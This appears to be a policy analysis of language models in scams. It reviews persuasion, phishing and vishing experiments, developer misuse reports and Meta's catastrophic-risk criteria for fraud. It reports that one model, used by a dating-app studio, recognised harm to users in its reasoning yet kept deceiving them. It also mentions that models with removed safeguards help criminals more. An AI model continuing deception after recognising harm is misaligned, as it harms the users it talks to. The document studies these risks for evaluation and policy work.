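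The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about romance scams. Gressel and colleagues had a model talk to the victim, while Mai and colleagues had models respond to a criminal who wanted plans, advice and materials. A model can refuse to plan a fraud, and each refusal scores 1 regardless of the model's knowledge, but a model asked to befriend somebody has no obvious reason to refuse. In the UK scores, actionability was 0.86 points lower on average when the prompts stated a criminal purpose, which supports this explanation.

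For a large automated operation, a model's ability to carry on the conversation matters more than its advice. A compound with manuals, a fake platform and its own money launderers already knows how to run a romance scam. Beginners do need advice, and refusals may hold them back until they find a model with its safeguards removed. The UK result is therefore mainly evidence about how many people enter the trade, while the week-long experiment helps show how far existing operations can grow. Meta includes grooming and messaging among the steps in its 2026 threat scenario, so a model could contribute to that scenario even if it refused every request in the UK study.

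Mai and colleagues made only simple attempts to get around safeguards and tested only text, so a determined criminal would probably get more help than their scores suggest. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Persuading strangers to give money away

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion with small amounts of real money. Online participants chatted for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, without being told which. The fundraisers' firm had collected over £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. All participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

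Compared with the control conversation, the fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the model raised 21.3 pence more. With 2,888 participants, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The human competition was also far stronger than in the romance-baiting experiment. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that such an advantage comes from the length and speed of the models' replies. When models and champion debaters tried to change people's political opinions, the debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly, which let them make many more factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

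Length and speed matter for scams because a supposed lover who answers every text at once with 300 words would look odd. Gressel and colleagues told their agent to write messages of 10 to 30 words. A scammer's model would therefore have to give up much of the length and speed that made the models so persuasive here, and the threefold lead in donations probably overstates what it could gain in a romance scam. Still, the slowed-down models matched some of the best debaters in the world, and an operator could run thousands of them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the limits on length and speed for donations, where they may matter less.

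The humans had a handicap that scammers don't have, because the chat software blocked copying and pasting and they could not type while waiting for a reply. Workers in scam compounds routinely paste from prepared scripts.

Participants in the political conversations were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. This would help someone selling a fake investment. The effect on donations faded, and the researchers could no longer detect it when they gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later. A scammer may not need a lasting effect, because the victim would have sent the money by then, and the scammer can write every day until that happens.

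The main weakness is that participants were giving away part of £1 they had only just received, and the cause was a genuine, well-known charity. Being persuaded to give it 21 pence is very different from being persuaded to send $50,000 to a stranger's trading platform. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes nearer to an investment scam. Participants divide a hypothetical sum between a stable and a risky fund while a model argues for one of them, then decide whether to put real bonus money behind their choice. Even there, participants know they are using an AI investment service, so the model doesn't have to win their trust under a false name.

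### Phishing emails and phone calls

Phishing experiments have the great advantage that they can involve people who don't know at that moment that they are being tested. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on about 7,700 employees of a German university, which allowed it as part of its security training. A script searched the web for each person's email address, and open-weight models then summarised the results and wrote a tailored email. Of the people who received one, 10.0 per cent clicked on the link. For generic emails, the rate was around 4 per cent, whether a person or a model had written them. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each tailored email, 24.2 per cent of recipients clicked, though there were only 99 of them.

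The headline estimate that tailoring by a model almost triples the click rate is probably too high. Most people who received generic emails had no public information online, and such people seem to click less on any email. Among employees with a small or medium amount of public information, about 12 per cent clicked on the model's tailored emails and 7 per cent on its generic one. This is less than a doubling, and the comparison includes only about 100 generic emails in each group.

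The model's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The researcher needed almost half an hour of work per click, which would cost about 72 cents even at the $1.50 an hour that WIRED found in one scam compound. The model was therefore cheaper per click, but much less persuasive.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment, found no such loss. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts each got clicks from 54 per cent of recipients, against 12 per cent for a control group. But the 101 participants were divided among four groups of about 25, so the true rate behind either 54 per cent could be from about 35 to 73 per cent. The German study is much larger and gives a better idea of what ordinary staff do at work, although it used weaker models and staff had received a warning about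 phishing beforehand.

A click is also a poor measure of loss in a long-form scam, because it takes only a moment and the person may close the page before typing anything. These experiments are more relevant to phishing, which Meta added to its examples in 2026, than to romance baiting.

The largest recent study of scam phone calls, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), had 4,100 American adults listen to recordings of calls or read transcripts, with no live conversation. The AI callers did about as well as human scammers, according to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the study. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not people thought they were hearing a machine. An economic analysis in the study also suggested that automated calls are already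 profitable with several models. That estimate needs caution because participants had nothing to lose and no live caller was pressuring them.

Learning to recognise artificial voices may not protect people much. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short scam openings to 22 listeners, who correctly identified the speaker as human or AI only 37.5 per cent of the time, less often than they would have by guessing. Most listeners mistook three-quarters of the AI clips for human and more than half of the human clips for AI. But the clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, and a long call gives a machine more chances to make mistakes.

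In two older experiments, AI systems held live calls. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), bots phoned participants who were playing company employees and tried to get confidential information from them. The secrets were part of the role, so participants had less reason to be careful than real employees would. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), the researchers played gullible victims themselves and checked whether the agent could complete the scams on real websites, including a bank transfer. This is a useful test of whether software can carry out the steps, but it cannot measure persuasion because the victims had decided in advance to believe everything.

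### Models in the victim's place

Some researchers use models in place of human victims, which is cheap and harms nobody. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play both scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese, based on ten common types of fraud. The scammer succeeded in only 4 to 5 per cent of them, and the victim recognised the scam in roughly a third. Many of the others reached the ten-turn limit, and at least a fifth broke down, mainly because a model's safety rules stopped it from continuing.

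The 4 per cent figure should not be used as p in the break-even formula, because a model playing a victim has no savings and isn't lonely, and nobody knows whether it is more or less gullible than a person. Ten turns is also far fewer than real scammers typically needed before they gave Chatterbox any payment details. The choice of models also affected the result, since the researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT models for refusing from the first turn to play a scammer. Yuan and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as estimates of how well real scams work. Their simulations are better suited to studying tactics, such as how often a victim model asks for proof or stalls.

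### Which results say most about real losses

A test predicts losses better if a real person responds, gives up something of value and believes the relationship is real. It also needs a fair comparison with a human scammer. No study meets all of these conditions. The main studies are ranked below by how well their designs predict losses from long-form scams.

| Rank | Study | Who responds | What they give up | Model against humans |
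|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gressel and colleagues | 22 volunteers over a week | A moment to install an app | 46% against 18% |
| 2 | Hackenburg and colleagues | 2,888 online participants, ten minutes | Part of a £1 bonus | 21.3p against 6.6p above control |
| 3 | Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 university employees | A click | 10.0% against 24.2% for tailored emails |
| 4 | Heiding and colleagues (calls) | 4,100 American adults | Nothing | About equal |
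| 5 | Mai and colleagues | Nobody; a model answers a criminal | Nothing | Not tested |
| 6 | Yuan and colleagues | Another model | Nothing | Not tested |

The order of the first two is debatable. The donation study is far larger, has better human competitors and involves money, and it would rank first on whether models can persuade strangers at all. But a ten-minute appeal for a real charity leaves out the false identity and growing attachment that make romance baiting work. The UK study ranks low only because it has no victim. It is still the best of the six on whether safeguards stop a beginner from getting advice.

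None of these studies gives a usable value of p. The ratio of the model's result to the human's is more likely to carry over to real scams, because the studies' low stakes inflate both results. That ratio is about 0.4 for tailored emails, 1 for recorded calls, 2.5 for app installations and 3 for donations.

An operation with plenty of accounts and targets could profit even at the bottom of that range. On the earlier estimates, an average conversation costs $1.50 to $8 with forced labour and about 20 cents with a model, so at a ratio of 0.4 the model would still bring in 3 to 16 times as many victims per dollar spent on conversation. But an operation short of accounts has to earn as much as possible from each one, and replacing its workers with the same model would cut its revenue by more than half.

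## What is known of criminals' use of language models

Some scam operations already use language models for much of their conversation with victims. The most detailed public evidence comes from AI developers, who ban customers they catch committing fraud and describe what they were doing. These cases prove that scammers use language models. There is much weaker evidence for the common claims that AI makes each scam earn more or has raised total losses.

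### From translation to whole conversations

In some of the earlier cases, scammers used the model mostly to translate. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts, probably run from Cambodia, that offered strangers high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. The accounts produced recruitment messages in six languages, including Swahili, Haitian Creole and Kinyarwanda. Few scam workers in Cambodia are likely to have known Kinyarwanda. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covered further networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the groups it banned repeatedly added AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new operations around it.

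A network that probably worked from around Poipet, in Cambodia, used ChatGPT more widely, both to deceive targets and to run its workplace. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes staff who used it to generate and translate messages to targets, invent dating profiles and investment experts, and make images of forged passports and legal notices. They also used it to write job adverts promising flights and meals, keep records of workers' debts and fines, and translate discussions about visas. Some conversations referred to escape attempts. The model seems to have made forced labour easier to manage without replacing it.

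The operation that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" automated more of its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the operation placed paid social media adverts for a dating agency, aimed at Indonesian men who liked golf and yachts. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him on to Telegram. There, some replies came from human workers and others were automated. A "mentor" who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages then pressed the man to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions". Gressel and colleagues expected a similar division of labour, with people keeping control of the final stage.

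Some criminals sell services that use language models to help other criminals. Anthropic (2025) identified a Telegram bot, marketed to romance scammers, that drafted replies to their targets and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model".

The most automated case is a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the studio advertised its service as fully human, but users, mainly in the United States, saw about three AI personas for every real person. Users had to buy coins to keep messaging. The studio hired gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do. A smaller model from another company suggested text replies to the workers, who often only had to tap one.

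| Operation | Main work of the model | People reached | Money loss established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram bot | Drafting replies for scammers | Unknown | None |
| Date Bait | Holding the first conversation, then helping staff | Perhaps hundreds at a time | None; scammers' messages suggest thousands of dollars a day |
| Poipet network | Translation, messages, profiles and forged documents | Perhaps hundreds | None; scammers mentioned victims who lost thousands of dollars |
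| Dating apps | Whole conversations | At least 25,000 in two weeks | None |

The Telegram bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, but nobody has counted the people those users wrote to.

The dating apps are by far the best evidence that a model can do this work on a large scale. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages through more than 4,700 personas. That is an average of up to 94 messages for each person reached, about three times as many as scammers wrote in an average Chatterbox conversation. At two minutes a message, the same work would have taken more than 500 people working 75 hours a week, the hours WIRED found in one compound.

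The studio also avoided two of the usual bottlenecks. It owned the platform, so no dating site could close its fake profiles, though it still needed Apple and Google to carry the apps. It made its money by selling coins, so it didn't need victims to make large transfers to mule accounts. But buying coins to continue a chat is very different from sending savings to a fake exchange, and Anthropic does not report that any persona asked for an investment. The case provides strong evidence about feigned courtship but little about the much larger payments in romance baiting.

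Date Bait probably took fairly small sums from each victim too. OpenAI thought it was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. If it also made thousands of dollars a day, the average loss was between tens of dollars and a few thousand. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200, although OpenAI converts it to $12,000, apparently by mistake. These sums fit the prediction that cheap conversation will lead operators to pursue people with less money, but they may equally reflect what young men in Indonesia can afford.

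### How much of the scam remains manual

Meta can observe scam operations because scammers use its platforms to find victims. Its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found that scammers used AI at every stage of their operations in the first half of 2026, but it found no operation that had automated all the stages. The remaining bottlenecks included setting up businesses that could convincingly accept money, moving that money while keeping the victim's trust, and laundering it. Platforms' experience in detecting automated accounts also limited the operations' growth.

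The romance scams in the developers' own cases still relied on teams of people. Date Bait had separate departments for finding leads, receiving them and supervising the work, and the Poipet network was still recruiting. Ari Redbord, head of policy at the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, gave a more dramatic account. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) quotes him as saying that work which once needed a team "now takes one person with a subscription". That may be true of writing messages or making a fake identity, but it doesn't describe these scams.

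One of Meta's examples of an enabling capability for Cyber 3 is creating and managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts. Meta has removed about 575,000 accounts that someone had created by script, mostly in Pakistan, and apparently stored for later use. It also removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that posted AI-generated images to find targets for gift-card fraud. A small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of that network. Criminals can therefore already create accounts in these numbers with ordinary software. An advanced model would help them only if its accounts lasted longer or behaved more convincingly, so an evaluator who only counted accounts would learn very little about uplift.

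### Why developers see only part of it

Developers can study only what passes through their own services. The dating-app studio used models from several companies for different jobs, and Anthropic had to share its findings with the others. OpenAI found that groups it had banned also appeared to be using other companies' models. If a scammer runs an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no account to ban and no record of the conversations. The UK experiments suggest that models with their safeguards removed are particularly willing to help criminals, so some of the models most useful to scammers may be ones whose use developers cannot observe. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many scammers use these models.

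A developer may not recognise a scam even on its own service. Anthropic found that the instructions for the dating personas looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and that neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that investigators sampled. In a few, it identified harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness, but still carried on. The case supports what Gressel and colleagues found when they tested safety filters on friendly conversations.

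Investigators often need a tip from outside. OpenAI began looking into the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic found the Telegram bot after one from an independent researcher. Meta cautions that what it observes depends on where and how it looks. Over about a month, it analysed prompts to its assistant that a filter had flagged as cyber misuse. Nearly 92 per cent involved developing software exploits, while fewer than 5 per cent involved social engineering, which means manipulating people. These figures do not show that few scammers use the assistant, because the filter looks for things like phishing kits and cloned websites and would not flag a request for an affectionate text message.

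Anthropic says that it chose its published cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical of misuse, so they can't be used to estimate the share of scams that use AI. The cases contain even less information about losses, because a developer can read a scammer's boast about a payment but can't see the bank account. Police might be able to match such claims to payments, but most victims never go to the police. In a survey by the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, only 15 per cent of people who had experienced online fraud reported it to the police. Those who do report it may not know whether a person or a model was writing to them.

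Police agencies have so far published little about how criminals use language models. As summarised by Riehle, *IOCTA 2026*, an assessment of internet crime by the European police agency Europol, describes generative AI as helping fraudsters make scams more convincing and personal, and presents the much greater scale that autonomous systems might bring as something expected in the future.

### Do scams that use AI earn more?

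Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, has compared scams with and without links to AI vendors. Burns Koven (2026) presented the results to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. The company counted a scam as AI-linked if public blockchains showed a connection to Chinese vendors of face-swapping software, deepfake tools or language models. AI-linked scams took an average of $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for other scams. They also received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for other scams.

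Burns Koven interpreted the gap as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* went further and described the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them. But Chainalysis compared different operations, and its figures don't include how many people each one approached, so they can't be used to calculate a conversion rate.

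Median daily revenue was $4,838 for AI-linked scams and $518 for the others. Dividing these medians by the average number of transfers gives about $138 and $133 per transfer. This estimate is rough because it mixes medians with averages, but it suggests that individual payments were about the same size. The AI-linked scams seem to have earned more a day mainly by receiving more payments.

The published gap in average takings may arise because larger operations are more likely to buy AI. Suppose that AI had no effect on takings, and that large operations take $5 million each and small ones $500,000. If 60 per cent of the operations that buy AI are large, against 5 per cent of the others, the averages are $3.2 million and $725,000, which is almost exactly the published gap.

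The same testimony gives good reason to suspect this. Scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times as "effective in dollar terms" as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. The buyers are probably established businesses and many of the regular scams tiny, since a batch of accounts is unlikely to multiply a given gang's income by 238. Busy operations also leave more payments on the blockchain, which gives Chainalysis more chances to connect them to a vendor.

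The comparison could also understate any effect of AI on earnings. Burns Koven pointed out that many scammers buy AI through traditional payment channels, which Chainalysis can't trace, so some of the scams counted as AI-free use it too. This error probably matters less than the difference in size. The comparison also includes face-swapping and deepfake tools, so even if the effect is real, language models might account for little of it.

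A better study would follow operations of similar size and age, and compare those that began buying AI with those that didn't. Even then, a gang might buy the tools because it was already growing. OpenAI judged, from evidence it called fragmentary, that how a scam reaches its targets plays a significant role in its success, however much AI the scammers use. In Date Bait, targeted adverts seemed to be a key driver. In "False Witness", fake law firms offered to recover money for people who had already been scammed. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate, yet the fraud was serious enough for the FBI to issue a public warning.

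### Has AI raised total losses?

Scammers' use of AI can rise without increasing losses. If a scam compound that has always translated messages by hand starts using ChatGPT, the number of AI-enabled scams goes up even if the compound steals the same amount as before.

TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) reports that AI-enabled scam activity grew by roughly 500 per cent over a year, a sixfold increase. Yet it traced about $35 billion in cryptocurrency to fraud in 2025, slightly less than the $38 billion for 2024. If AI-enabled scams had accounted for 5 per cent of the 2024 total and their takings had risen sixfold, they would have taken about $11.4 billion in 2025, and takings from all other scams would have had to fall by about a third. Existing scams switching to AI would explain such a fall much better than a wave of additional scams would. The growth in "activity" may also have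 been mostly in attempts or reports and brought in far less money.

TRM warns against treating the lower total as a real decline, because victims often report late or never, and later discoveries usually raise its estimates. Chainalysis, which counts differently, called 2025 a record year. It had identified at least $14 billion and expected the total to exceed $17 billion. The two companies' estimates differ by a factor of about two, and one shows a fall while the other shows a rise.

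A clear increase in scam losses would not show that AI was the cause, because scammers also gained better phishing services and larger laundering networks over the same period. Burns Koven lists both alongside AI when explaining the growth. To attribute extra losses to language models, investigators would need to know which scams used them and how much those scams would have taken without them. Developers have some information about which scams used their models, and banks, exchanges and police have some of the data needed to estimate what the scams would otherwise have taken.

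## Why Meta counts scams as catastrophic

To be included in Meta's framework, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta defines each criterion in a sentence or two but does not explain how any outcome on its list meets them. Scams meet the criteria less clearly than most of the other outcomes, because criminals already use them to steal enormous sums, the losses build up over months, and some victims get money back.

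### A path that criminals already follow

A plausible outcome needs an identifiable causal pathway and at least one threat scenario along it that evaluators can simulate. Scams clearly meet both requirements. Criminals already carry out every step that Meta names, from choosing victims to moving the money, and evaluators can safely simulate much of this, as UK AISI and Gressel et al. did.

Even if a model enables more fraud, the harm may stay well short of catastrophe if scammers run out of accounts or ways to launder money. Meta kept nuclear weapons off its main list for a similar reason, arguing that the main obstacle there is access to materials, which a model cannot provide, rather than expert knowledge. Laundering could be the equivalent obstacle for scams.

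But software could move money between accounts, and Meta lists this as an example of an enabling capability. Meta also doesn't have to show that any current model can do it. In 2025 Meta wrote that its catastrophic outcomes "do not reflect" what its models could do at the time, and in 2026 it changed this to "need not reflect".

Cyber 3 is a little harder to defend on the simulation criterion than it was in 2025, when Meta described a threat scenario as one essential part of the pathway. Meta now tries to simulate pathways from end to end. An ethical test can't steal someone's savings and launder them, so evaluators will always have to estimate how the last stages would go. But they can't release a pathogen either, and it would be odd to demand more realism for scams than for weapons. Cyber 3 still meets the criterion about as well as anything on the list.

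### How much harm is enough

The second criterion requires devastating harm on a large scale, and Meta's glossary specifies harm to humanity. The case for including scams starts with the number of victims. At an average loss of $50,000, a total of $50 billion would mean a million victims, many of whom would lose most of what they had. A large company can spread a loss among its shareholders and insurers and earn the money back, but a retired person usually can't. F-Secure's *Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2025* (2025) describes the toll as psychological and social as well as financial, and adds that many victims are too ashamed to speak out. Some victims fall into debt, become ill or kill themselves. Suicides may be the best available explanation of Meta's phrase about large-scale casualties, though Meta doesn't mention them.

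One argument against counting scams as catastrophic is that societies already withstand them on a very large scale. AI CERTs puts US losses to cyber fraud at nearly $21 billion in 2025, which is less than a thousandth of the country's annual economic output. Losses five times as large would ruin many more households, but hospitals, banks and governments would keep working. Unlike a war or an earthquake, fraud also transfers wealth instead of destroying it.

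The argument about transfers is weak, because the money goes to criminal organisations that spend some of it on trafficking workers and bribing officials. The argument about scale is better, but Meta does not hold its other outcomes to such a high standard. An attacker can meet the scenario for Cyber 1, Meta's first cybersecurity outcome, by holding one company to ransom, provided the financial loss is significant. If that counts as catastrophic, emptying a million savings accounts should too. A critic could fairly reply that Cyber 1 is also too broad.

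Automation might reduce forced labor, one of the scam industry's worst harms, because operators would need fewer workers. Anyone estimating the total harm would have to weigh that reduction against the harm to additional scam victims, and it isn't obvious which is larger if each additional victim loses a few hundred dollars.

Scams could become catastrophic in Meta's sense, but only at a scale well above today's. The wording of Cyber 3 sets a lower bar, because a "significant" financial loss need not be devastating. To stay consistent with Meta's criterion for catastrophe, an evaluator would have to read "significant" as something like hundreds of thousands of ruined households.

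### What would have to be new

Under the 2025 text, an outcome was net new if nobody could yet bring it about "with existing tools and resources" at the scale described, by the actor described or for the cost described. This excluded harms that criminals could already cause without a new model. In 2026 Meta added the words "but without access to general-purpose AI", so the comparison is now with a world that has today's phones, payment systems and ordinary software but no general-purpose models.

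Suppose the outcome is $50 billion in losses a year. Criminals could steal $25 billion without general-purpose AI, $50 billion with models already on the market, and $52 billion with Meta's next model. Under the 2025 wording, the outcome is no longer new because existing tools are enough to cause it, so Meta would have grounds to remove it from the list. Under the 2026 wording, it stays on the list because criminals without general-purpose AI could steal only half as much.

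The change makes sense. Under the old wording, AI developers could make a harm common and then drop it from their lists for that reason. The dating-app studio now supports listing Cyber 3, because it suggests what general-purpose AI makes possible. Before the change, it would have counted against listing Cyber 3, because it suggested that existing tools were nearly sufficient.

The drawback is that an outcome can stay on the list even if the next model adds almost nothing to it. Meta addresses this when it rates a model. For its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta compared the model's skill at deceiving simulated victims with that of open-weight models already available, and decided that a slight lead did not justify a high rating. Its baseline is therefore a world without AI when it lists an outcome, but a world that already has other models when it rates a release. With the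 second baseline, a series of small increases could go unnoticed. If ten successive models each raised losses by 5 per cent, total losses would rise by 63 per cent.

Even with the more generous comparison, scams fit poorly, because criminals already stole so much before they had language models. Griffin and Mei's estimate of $27.8 billion a year covers 2021 to 2023, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. For 2025, AI CERTs reports that the FBI linked about $893 million of US losses to AI, or roughly 4 per cent of the total. The real share is probably higher, since many victims can't tell whether a person or an AI was writing to them, but older methods clearly still bring in a lot of money.

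Fraud is old, so only its scale, its perpetrators or its cost can be new. Meta now introduces these three with "e.g." where the 2025 text had "i.e.", so it may also accept other kinds of novelty, such as speed.

Scale is the most convincing reason to count scams as catastrophic. No scam compound could hire enough people to hold a hundred times as many conversations as it does today. If automation made that possible, and the supply of accounts and the capacity to launder money kept pace, losses could exceed anything scammers could cause by hand. But Meta does not state how large losses must be to qualify. If today's losses are already "significant", criminals have brought about the outcome mostly without AI, and it isn't new.

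Meta doesn't specify who commits the scams in Cyber 3, whereas its first chemical and biological outcome specifies people of low and moderate skill. A model might create a new kind of perpetrator by letting one person do what now takes a guarded compound with hundreds of workers. But a lone fraudster who steals as much as a compound does no more damage to victims than the compound did. The change becomes serious when thousands of people start committing fraud this way, because the scale of the fraud then increases.

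Cyber 3 most easily counts as net new on cost, but that is also the least meaningful basis. Meta's threat scenario already requires a scam to be significantly cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI, so any operation that fits the scenario is new in cost or speed by definition. Cheaper fraud also need not mean more fraud when scammers are limited by how much money they can launder. Cyber 3 is meaningfully net new only if it refers to losses far beyond those that scammers cause by hand, and Meta's wording does not require this.

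### Gradual losses and partial remedies

An outcome meets Meta's last criterion if, once it occurs, either people feel its catastrophic effects immediately or those effects are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

Long-form scams are hardly immediate, since each takes weeks or months and a national loss builds up from many thousands of them. Someone defending Meta's choice could argue for measuring immediacy from the point when the victims' money has gone, but every outcome would then count as immediate, because Meta defines each one by harm that has already happened. A wave of fraud that grows over a year also gives banks time to delay suspicious transfers, platforms time to close accounts, and developers time to ban customers.

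The case for Cyber 3 therefore depends on showing that the harm is irremediable. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it. Victims can recover the money only if the recipient returns it or the police seize it, and launderers move it on quickly. Money in ordinary bank accounts can be just as hard to recover. In a 2025 Reuters article that The Pulitzer Prizes republished, Jeff Horwitz described how scammers took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. A former colleague who trusted her lost C$40,000. A police investigator helped trace C$65,000 of the victims' money to Nigeria, but it had gone into bank accounts "that we can't touch". A refund cannot undo a suicide, and a late one may do little for someone who has already fallen ill or lost a home.

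US authorities have, however, returned money to some scam victims and seized billions of dollars in bitcoin in the case against Chen Zhi. Scam losses usually build up gradually and can be partly recovered, which is a problem for Cyber 3 under Meta's 2026 text. The text gives harms that "unfold gradually" and harms that are "partially remediable" as examples of catastrophic harms that may not satisfy all four criteria, and leaves them to other safety and integrity processes.

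Meta presumably rules out only outcomes where remedies can undo most of the damage. Almost every harm can be partly remedied. A company hit by ransomware may have backups, and doctors can treat some people exposed to a chemical weapon. If any remedy at all ruled an outcome out, Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes would be nearly empty. With scams, seizing the scammer's bitcoin does not by itself return anything to victims, and a bank that refunds a customer takes on the loss itself.

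This is a good answer for money already lost, but "inevitable" also implies that nobody can prevent further losses. That depends partly on how Meta releases the model. If the model runs on Meta's servers, the company can ban scammers, add safeguards or withdraw the model while losses are still growing. Meta cannot recall an open-weight model, although banks and platforms could still limit the damage. Cyber 3 therefore fits this criterion much better for an open-weight release, but Meta applies it to both kinds of release.

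Loss of control, the newest risk area in the framework, may also take a long time to do harm. But Meta defines it as a situation in which humans cannot feasibly regain control, which makes it irremediable. Cyber 3 has no such condition, so on the most natural reading it fails the fourth criterion. Since Meta aims to include risks that satisfy all four criteria, that failure should be enough to exclude it.

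There is still a good reason to keep scams in the framework. Meta's enforcement staff can close accounts on Facebook, but they can't protect someone who is talking to a scammer on Telegram or a dating app. A rule about model releases can stop Meta's model from helping scammers on any platform. Meta could openly loosen the fourth criterion for this reason.

### Meta as the owner of the platforms

The criteria don't fully explain the choice, but Meta's business might help explain it. Scammers look for victims on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and a model that let them run many more scams would cause problems for all three. This is an inference, because Meta does not give this reason in either version of the framework.

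The wording of Cyber 3 offers some support. Meta lists "infrastructure evasion" and "multi-platform coordination" among the steps of a scam, and its example about accounts involves getting past "detection and verification systems". People whose job is to remove fake accounts would think of these things first.

*Scams Are Bad for Business* (Meta, 2025) reports that Meta's teams disrupted nearly 12 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, and that more than 50 financial institutions share information with Meta. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it had disabled over 150,000 more such accounts in an operation with the FBI and the Thai police, who made 21 arrests. In August, Meta (2026) described a scam-alert model for WhatsApp and said that it publishes the model's weights so that researchers can check that the model looks only for scams.

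Meta also has a commercial reason to worry about scams. In its 2025 statement, it argued that they undermine trust in its "entire advertising ecosystem", which it called the foundation of its business model.

Meta also makes money from scams. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. That total includes adverts for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so the revenue from scams alone would be lower. According to another document, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam adverts, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion of these adverts a day, as well as 22 billion scam attempts that involved no paid advertising, such as fake dating profiles.

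The documents also describe limits on enforcement. Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. If they were less certain but still suspected a scam, Meta charged the advertiser more for adverts as a deterrent. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta expected regulatory fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months.

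Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and said that Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. He said the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far that year.

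A fall in reports could mean that there are fewer scams, or that users have given up reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about scam messages, which would discourage most people from reporting. Comparing Meta's removal figures with those of other companies doesn't help much. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that Google removed 415 million scam adverts in 2024, but also that no platform publishes how common scams are. A higher number of removals could therefore reflect stricter enforcement or more fraud.

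Another document gives an estimate by Meta's safety staff that one in three scams that succeed against Americans involves a Meta platform. Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, wonders how much of this involvement comes from scammers using WhatsApp to talk to people they found elsewhere. He is harsher about the higher advertising prices, because Meta keeps the extra money and so has a reason to keep accepting suspicious adverts.

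Reuters does not connect any of these decisions with the framework, and the revenue could have influenced Meta in either direction. A company that earns billions of dollars from scam adverts has a reason not to call fraud catastrophic, but also a reason to look serious about it when regulators are paying attention. In October 2024, about four months before Meta published the first framework, executives gave chief executive Mark Zuckerberg a plan to concentrate enforcement on countries where they expected regulators to act soon.

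Meta treats scams differently as an advertising platform and as an AI developer. In 2022 it classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem, but less than three years later it listed large-scale fraud alongside biological weapons. Both ratings could be right, since one advert does far less harm than a large automated operation. The difference in the evidence Meta requires is harder to explain. It wanted near certainty before banning an advertiser for fraud that was probably already happening, but under its framework it would hold back a model that "could substantially contribute" to fraud.

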